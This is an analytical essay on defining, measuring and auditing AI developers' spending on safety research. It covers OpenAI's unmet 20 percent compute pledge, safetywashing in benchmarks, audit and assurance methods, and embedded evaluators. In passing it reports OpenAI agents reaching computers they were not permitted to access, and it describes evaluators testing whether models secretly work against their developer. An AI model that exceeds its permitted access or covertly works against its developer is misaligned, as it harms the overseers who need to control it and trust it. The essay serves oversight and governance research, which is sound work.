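A company knows a project's purpose when it spends the money, which is when it has to record the expense. But a project often has several purposes. Casper and colleagues would exempt work from their count only if the developer does it solely to reduce risks to society and it doesn't also make the model more capable. This test is much stricter than one based on a project's main purpose, and a lot of interpretability research would fail it. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator who knows less than the company could separate them.

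It therefore proposes publication as the test. A developer could use its required safety compute as it liked, provided it published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. It would then have little reason to do capability research with that compute, because its competitors would share the benefit. The Project acknowledges that a company may keep its best code out of such experiments, making them less relevant.

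Publication works better as a condition for new research than as a measure of existing research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted safety papers from three developers and warned that companies may hold back results that would help competitors, or not bother to write them up. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify the titles of 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Commenters replied that the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that developers rarely publish the work that improves their best models. If they are right, the share is a poor measure of how the companies divide their research.

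Counting by team looks simpler because payroll records show who works where, but outsiders don't have those records. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a March 2026 Bloomberg column that Mint also published, provides an outside estimate. After the developers declined to give figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to look for safety staff in LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

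Glass.ai counted broadly. It looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows, and participants in programs that reward people for finding faults. It also treated security and the protection of users' mental health as safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses a narrower count and lists the equivalent of 30 full-time technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai found 119 people at Anthropic and 254 at the other three companies combined. The dates and the companies differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions.

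Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 was materially too low. It didn't give its own estimate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said the estimates were too low and didn't give their own.

Anthropic has a good objection to counting by team. An engineer on a product team may spend most of the week on safeguards, and a count based on public profiles would probably leave her out. Government statisticians had the same problem with research in general. One survey form reprinted by NCSES covers research wherever it takes place in a company, even outside the research department. But the objection doesn't explain why Anthropic can't estimate the time its staff spend on safety. Amazon made a similar argument to the SEC about research.

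Counting by team can also overstate the figure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. A reorganization can also change the figure even when the work stays the same. OpenAI dissolved the team behind its 20 percent pledge within a year. If the members had continued the same experiments in other departments, a count by team would have shown that team's spending falling to zero.

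### Can a company measure the effect on safety?

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace arguments about what counts as safety with a measurement. They tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to show that a model is safe, measure anything other than general ability. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and combine them into one capability score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most. For 26 chat models, it captured about 71 percent of the variation.
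2. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score means safer.
3. Compare the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means that the most capable model is also the safest, the next most capable is the next safest, and so on.

The table shows some of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral judgments | 82.2% |
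| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with each other at about 67.5 percent on average, so the first three tests in the table are hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on the tests at the bottom of the table.

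The answer can depend on the choice of metric. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on one set of questions, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure that isolates calibration error had a 20.1 percent correlation with accuracy on the same questions.

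Later research suggests benchmarks are even less suitable for classifying costs. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias, often ranked models quite differently. One well-known bias measure, BBQ-accuracy, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

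*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's headline score. On one measure, R-Judge's correlation with a general knowledge test fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. The correlations Ren and colleagues reported for 26 models could be similarly unstable.

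An accountant would also have trouble using these results even if the benchmarks were perfect. Ren and colleagues compared different models, which shows whether a benchmark tracks capability but not whether a particular project made a model safer. To show that a project did, a developer would have to test the same model with and without the new method. The result would come only after the developer had recorded the cost, and a failed experiment would have no effect to measure. Dangerous-capability tests would also show no improvement, since they reveal a danger without reducing it.

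*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the broader objection that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as the model. A model's chemistry skill can help a student or a poisoner. Measured effects are still useful evidence about a company's claims, but they can't determine which costs belong in the category.

### One developer, three shares

This example shows how much the choice of definition changes the safety research figure for a hypothetical developer with $10 billion of research cost. The narrow definition covers only research done solely to reduce risks to society, with no expected benefit to the model's abilities. The middle definition is the one drafted above. The broad definition covers everything that makes the developer's models safer or better behaved, including routine work. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

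| Cost | Total | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on deception and control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Interpretability | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Compute for automated safety researchers | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Training from human feedback | 800 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| Security of model weights | 250 | 0 | 20 | 250 |
| Monitoring of released models | 300 | 30 | 30 | 300 |
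| Content moderation | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| All other research | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **260** | **550** | **2,000** |
| **Share of research cost** | | **2.6%** | **5.5%** | **20%** |

All the amounts are invented. The example also assumes that:

- the developer records every item as research expense, although Topic 730 would exclude some of the routine work
- each row includes its share of indirect costs and of failed work, and no cost appears twice
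- all the interpretability work has safety as its main purpose, but the developer expects it to improve its models as well, and the same is true of the automated researchers' work
- $50 million of the human feedback cost is for developing refusals of dangerous requests
- $20 million of the security cost is for research into protection beyond what the business needs
- $30 million of the monitoring cost is for designing new monitors

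Using different definitions, the developer could correctly say that it spends a fifth of its research budget on safety, and a critic could correctly say that it spends less than 3 percent. All three totals are below the one-third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues called for.

A change in priorities also affects the three shares differently. Suppose the developer takes $100 million from work on making its model more pleasant to talk to and puts it into experiments on deception. The narrow share rises to 3.6 percent and the middle share to 6.5 percent, but the broad share stays at 20 percent because the broad definition already included both activities.

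The denominator also affects the share. If the developer moved the $470 million of routine monitoring and moderation out of research and into the cost of serving customers, the middle share would rise from 5.5 to 5.8 percent without any new safety research.

### The case for and against one category

The best argument for a common definition of AI safety research is that the 1974 definition of research and development in Statement No. 2, though vague in places, gave investors and researchers a total they could study. A common safety category could do the same even if companies disagreed about what it included, because readers could at least see whether a company's spending was rising as long as the definition stayed the same. It would also give spending pledges a fixed meaning.

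The definition of safety research may also affect policy. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Such a rule would therefore be riskier if the definition included a lot of work that advances both safety and capability.

Researchers disagree about which safety work matters, which is one argument against a common category. A single total would count $100 million spent on teaching refusals the same as $100 million spent on detecting deception, though some people would regard one of them as nearly worthless. The FASB has objected that expense categories based on purpose require too much judgment, and that objection would also apply here.

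A fixed definition could also go out of date. Ren and colleagues expect larger models to solve some of today's safety problems and make others worse. Casper and colleagues recommend that standards bodies review their accounting rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year. That suits a fast-moving field, but each revision would make new figures harder to compare with old ones.

A definition that excluded safety work with commercial value could also discourage useful research. Developers are most likely to adopt safety methods that also make their models better, but a company that wanted a high safety figure would have a reason to prefer projects with no commercial value.

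These objections are stronger against a single total than against a breakdown by activity, like the rows in the table. Casper and colleagues similarly want developers to itemize their compute and costs so that others can see how developers reached their totals. If a developer reported all eight rows and showed the counted part of each mixed row separately, readers could work out the narrow, middle and broad shares themselves. The developer would still have to decide how much of its $800 million of human feedback training was for refusing dangerous requests.

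## Could a reported figure for AI safety research be trusted?

Even if developers agreed on a definition, outsiders would need a way to check the amounts. They currently have mostly executives' statements, which specify little. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent is the best-documented example.

### Claims about compute and staff

OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team, and disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to that amount. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused this team's requests. The news site OODA Loop carried a similar account from a team member. Jan Leike, the team's co-lead, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes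 been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but some feared that talking would lose them their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. The team very probably received far less than 20 percent, though how much less is harder to say. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes an investigation by *The New Yorker* that put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute.

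It is also unclear how much compute the team should have had by then. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent, and suggested three readings. The table counts the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 as 100 units. The yearly amounts in the last row are one example of how that row's reading could work.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
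|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

The first reading requires four times as much compute as the others. Under the last one, a team with 1 unit in its first year was on schedule. The wording doesn't rule out that reading, but it is very generous to OpenAI, since a company could do almost nothing for three years and still claim to be keeping its promise. It's also unclear whether safety work by other teams counted.

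In August 2026 OpenAI published a different 20 percent figure, saying that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a developer spends $200 million on compute and the monitor covers $50 million of it, monitoring adds $10 million, or just under 5 percent of the new $210 million total. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI isn't devoting 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but the headline above that explanation refers to AI companies devoting 20 percent of their resources to it.

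The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes a report, based on accounts from 10 current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term, foundational research to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, responded in early 2026 that such research took up the majority of the company's compute and investment. Chen and the employees could both be right. For example, if research fell from 80 to 55 percent of compute, it would still have the majority. Chen may also classify as foundational some language-model work that the employees would call product development.

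Anthropic's chief executive was vaguer, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. "Efforts" could mean money, staff or compute. They also include informing the public and arguing for regulation, which the draft definition in the previous section leaves out.

The share can also depend on the period the figure covers. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after further incidents in which its agents reached computers they weren't supposed to, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety research, and then pauses a training run that used 40 units. Safety research's share rises from 5 to 8.3 percent, although the developer does no more of it than before.

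Staffing claims have similar gaps. If a developer says it has moved 100 researchers to safety, a reader needs to know how many safety researchers it already had, how long the new ones will stay and what they did before. Some may already have been building safeguards in a product team and would now be doing the same work under a different manager.

Developers could report more precise figures, and OpenAI already publishes some measures of its internal work. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) cites its report of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But even precise figures can omit information a reader needs. Suppose a developer says it has cut the processors it allocates to its newest models by 60 percent and given its other models 20 percent more. A reader can't work out from these changes what share each group receives, or whether the total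 rose. The total would have risen if the newest models started with less than a quarter of the processors, and fallen if they started with more.

### What a financial audit would add

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements as a whole follow GAAP "in all material respects". To decide what is material, auditors usually start with a threshold, such as a small percentage of profit or revenue, and then consider whether smaller errors matter because of their nature. They test the company's controls and examine samples of its transactions, so they don't see every invoice.

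The hypothetical developer from the previous section has $10 billion of research cost and $550 million of safety research under the draft definition. If its revenue is $20 billion and its auditor sets the threshold at 1 percent of revenue, the threshold is $200 million. If the developer then labeled $150 million of ordinary model training as safety research, its safety figure would rise to $700 million, which is 27 percent too high.

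The mistake is smaller than the auditor's threshold, but an auditor who tests only total research expense would miss it even with a much lower threshold. That total is $10 billion whichever label the developer uses.

An audit would make it harder to invent costs, because the auditor compares wages and compute bills with payroll records and invoices. It would also give readers a fairly reliable figure for total research spending to compare the safety figure with. But it would not check how that total was split between safety and other research, which is what readers most need checked.

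How far the figure can be trusted also depends on where the company publishes it. The auditor's opinion normally covers a figure in the notes to the financial statements, unless the company is allowed to mark it as unaudited, but it doesn't cover one in a blog post, a safety report or management's discussion. To audit the figure, the auditor would need a definition of AI safety research to test it against, and GAAP doesn't provide one.

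If a company's chief executive regularly sees a figure for safety research spending, the segment rule, ASU 2023-07, could bring that figure into the notes to the financial statements without any new law, much as it could for a small drug company's projects. The figure would be based on the definition of safety research in the chief executive's report.

### A separate engagement, and the records it needs

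A company can also hire an accountant to check a single figure outside its financial statements. Accountants call this an assurance or attestation engagement, and companies already use it for figures such as greenhouse gas emissions. In an examination, the accountant does enough work to give an opinion, much as in an audit. In a review, the accountant does less work and reports only whether anything came up that would require a material change to the figure. "Assured" can refer to either, so a reader needs to know which one the company paid for.

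The accountant needs criteria that are objective, complete and available to readers. The phrase "a substantial fraction of our efforts" wouldn't meet that standard, but a written definition with lists of what counts probably could, provided the company also published its rules for dividing shared costs.

The threshold for errors would relate to the safety figure itself. At 5 percent of $550 million it would be $27.5 million, so the $150 million mistake would be far too large to ignore. To find it, the accountant would need a register of projects, each with a code and a written purpose dated before the work began. Every computing job would have to carry one of those codes. A test of the compute cost might then go like this:

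1. Compare the total cost of compute with the audited accounts, and the total hours with the logs from the clusters.
2. Pick a sample of jobs labelled as safety research and check that each belongs to a registered project.
3. Have a technical specialist look at the code and results from those jobs, to see whether the work matches the stated purpose.
4. Pick a second sample from all the other jobs, in case the company has left some safety research out.

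Suppose compute accounts for $300 million of the safety figure. The accountant samples 200 jobs of similar cost and finds that 20 were ordinary product work. That suggests an overstatement of 10 percent, or $30 million. With a sample this size, the true share could easily be anywhere from 6 to 14 percent, so the overstatement could be anywhere from $18 million to $42 million. The accountant would probably test more jobs before deciding whether the company has to correct the figure.

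Assigning pay to projects requires time records, because many researchers divide their week between several. Researchers dislike filling in these records, and entries made from memory at the end of the month are not very accurate. But defense contractors already track costs for each of their own research projects, so keeping such records is feasible when money depends on it.

OpenAI seems to have some of the records it would need to support a figure for safety research. Its researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to *The Irish Times*, so there should be a record of who asked for capacity and who got it. But a team may use its credits for something other than what it proposed. OpenAI is also reviewing logs of its agents' activity going back to January 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, so it keeps at least some records for many months. Those logs may not include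 costs or project codes.

The company would have to use the same allocation rule every year. If it charged safety researchers for average use one year and for reserved capacity the next, the figure could rise or fall by a third even if the work stayed the same.

When a company changes its definition of safety research, it should recalculate the figures for earlier years. Suppose the developer reports $550 million one year, then widens its definition to include the $270 million it spends on running monitors, and reports $900 million the next. Spending seems to have grown by 64 percent. Under the new definition, the first year's figure would have been $820 million, so the real increase was about 10 percent.

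The weak point is the written purpose. An accountant can confirm that a researcher wrote it in advance and that the work roughly fits it, but researchers who know the definition will learn which words make their work qualify. Like defense audits, an assurance report wouldn't test the quality of the research.

### Who could do the checking?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to "self-police" AI development, in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor of internal controls could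 examine how a company classifies its compute, but only if the company includes that among the controls to be tested.

Two state measures, California's AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315, also provide for outside auditors for AI, but it is unclear whether either would cover spending. For example, if auditors are to compare a developer's conduct with its published safety commitments, they would check spending only if the developer had committed to an amount, and a developer could avoid the check by not publishing one.

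Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, may be better placed than either kind of auditor to check a reported figure. Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. A pledge to spend a certain share of compute on safety is a commitment, so checking it would be part of their role.

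In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The White House accord advocated similar steps for the industry. Amodei's outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. None of them requires reporting or auditing of safety spending.

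On 16 November, OpenAI signed its first evaluator agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can use model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to researchers, but the listed access does not include budgets, invoices or compute accounts.

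Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

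Those terms would make a spending figure hard to check. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator that a large run labelled as safety research was really product work. Without the compute logs, the evaluator might have no proof beyond the engineer's word, and could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access for evaluators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

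An accountant and an evaluator would check a reported figure better together. The evaluator can tell an experiment on deception from an ordinary training run, and the accountant can check that the hours and dollars add up. But the evaluator's skills are scarce, and six people who spend four months classifying old computing jobs can't use that time to look for dangerous behavior.

### Three uses for the figure

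How far readers can trust the figure also depends on what a company gains or loses by reporting it. If developers publish it only for information, they gain mostly in reputation, which can help them recruit. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. A high safety share could attract candidates in the same way. A developer would therefore have some reason to define safety generously, and one with a low share might publish nothing. But a developer gains little from a modest exaggeration, and former employees could dispute it.

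A minimum share would create a much stronger incentive. If the law required 10 percent, the developer with $550 million of safety research would be $450 million short. It could move that much compute and staff into new safety projects, or it could reclassify part of the $750 million it spends on human feedback training, which it doesn't currently count. Chinese manufacturers relabelled other expenses as research when a tax cut depended on reaching an exact threshold, and relabelling expenses as safety research is probably easier. A developer could also comply honestly but wastefully, by running large, unnecessary experiments to use up compute.

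The method that exposed the Chinese companies wouldn't work here because it depended on thousands of companies clustering just above a threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count only five to ten firms building frontier systems in the United States. But with so few companies, a regulator could examine each one closely.

The third use is as a trigger for regulation. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that rules could apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development, or on compute. They prefer this to a threshold based on the compute used to train one model, because it is hard to define which compute counts. They ask, for example, whether to include compute used to generate training data, repeat a failed run, or design the model with help from an earlier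 one.

An annual research total for the whole company avoids most questions about how to divide compute between models, because all of it counts. A listed company's research total is also audited, although a diversified company like Alphabet would still have to separate AI from its other research. A safety figure lacks these advantages because someone has to decide which part of the total counts as safety research.

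If regulation applies only above a spending threshold, companies near the threshold want to report less AI research. The effect on safety research depends on whether it counts toward the threshold. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion, and a company spends $1.05 billion, including $30 million on safety. If safety research is exempt, the company's countable spending is $1.02 billion, and it can escape regulation by relabelling a little over $20 million of other research as safety. If safety research counts, relabelling gains nothing, but every dollar spent on real safety research brings the company closer to being regulated. This discouragement of safety research seems less serious than the relabelling problem, because a company close to the threshold could cut any kind of research to stay below it. The largest developers spend far too much for either rule to affect them.

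### Is a flawed figure better than none?

OpenAI's pledge shows why even a rough figure is worth publishing. About ten months after the announcement, outsiders learned that the Superalignment team had received less compute than promised. OpenAI had already disbanded the team by then. If the company had published the team's share of compute each quarter, outsiders could have asked about the gap much earlier, even with a loose definition of what counted. If the true share was 2 percent, a definition loose enough to double the figure would still have produced 4 percent, against a pledge of 20 percent.

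People inside the company can also contradict a published number. Kahn's sources could say that the team got too little, but they had no official figure to dispute. And if the amount matters to investors, a listed company that publishes a false figure risks action by the SEC or its shareholders, while one that uses a phrase like "substantial fraction" takes much less risk.

Critics can object that readers will mistake such a figure for a measure of safety. According to Tom's Hardware, David Robinson, who led safety transparency work at OpenAI until he left in October 2026, argues that the company tends to fix safety problems only after they emerge. A developer that worked this way might report a surge in safety research spending after every serious incident, while one that had prevented the incident with a cheap precaution would report less. Better methods can also lower the figure without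 making anything less safe, for example if researchers learn to run the same deception tests with a tenth of the compute.

Assurance could make this worse, because an accountant's report would confirm that a company had followed its chosen definition, but many readers would take it to mean that the company was spending enough. Under the three definitions in the previous section, an accountant could assure the same developer's safety share at 2.6, 5.5 or 20 percent. The confusion over OpenAI's monitoring cost suggests that once a number reaches a headline, people soon misread it even if it was carefully explained.

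These objections matter most when readers compare companies. If one developer reports 5 percent and another 7, the difference could easily come from how they classify interpretability or human feedback. The objections matter less when readers compare a company's figure with its own pledge or earlier figures, provided it keeps the same definition or restates past figures when the definition changes. Cheaper experiments might explain a fall from 6 percent to 2, but outsiders would at least know to ask the company for the reason.
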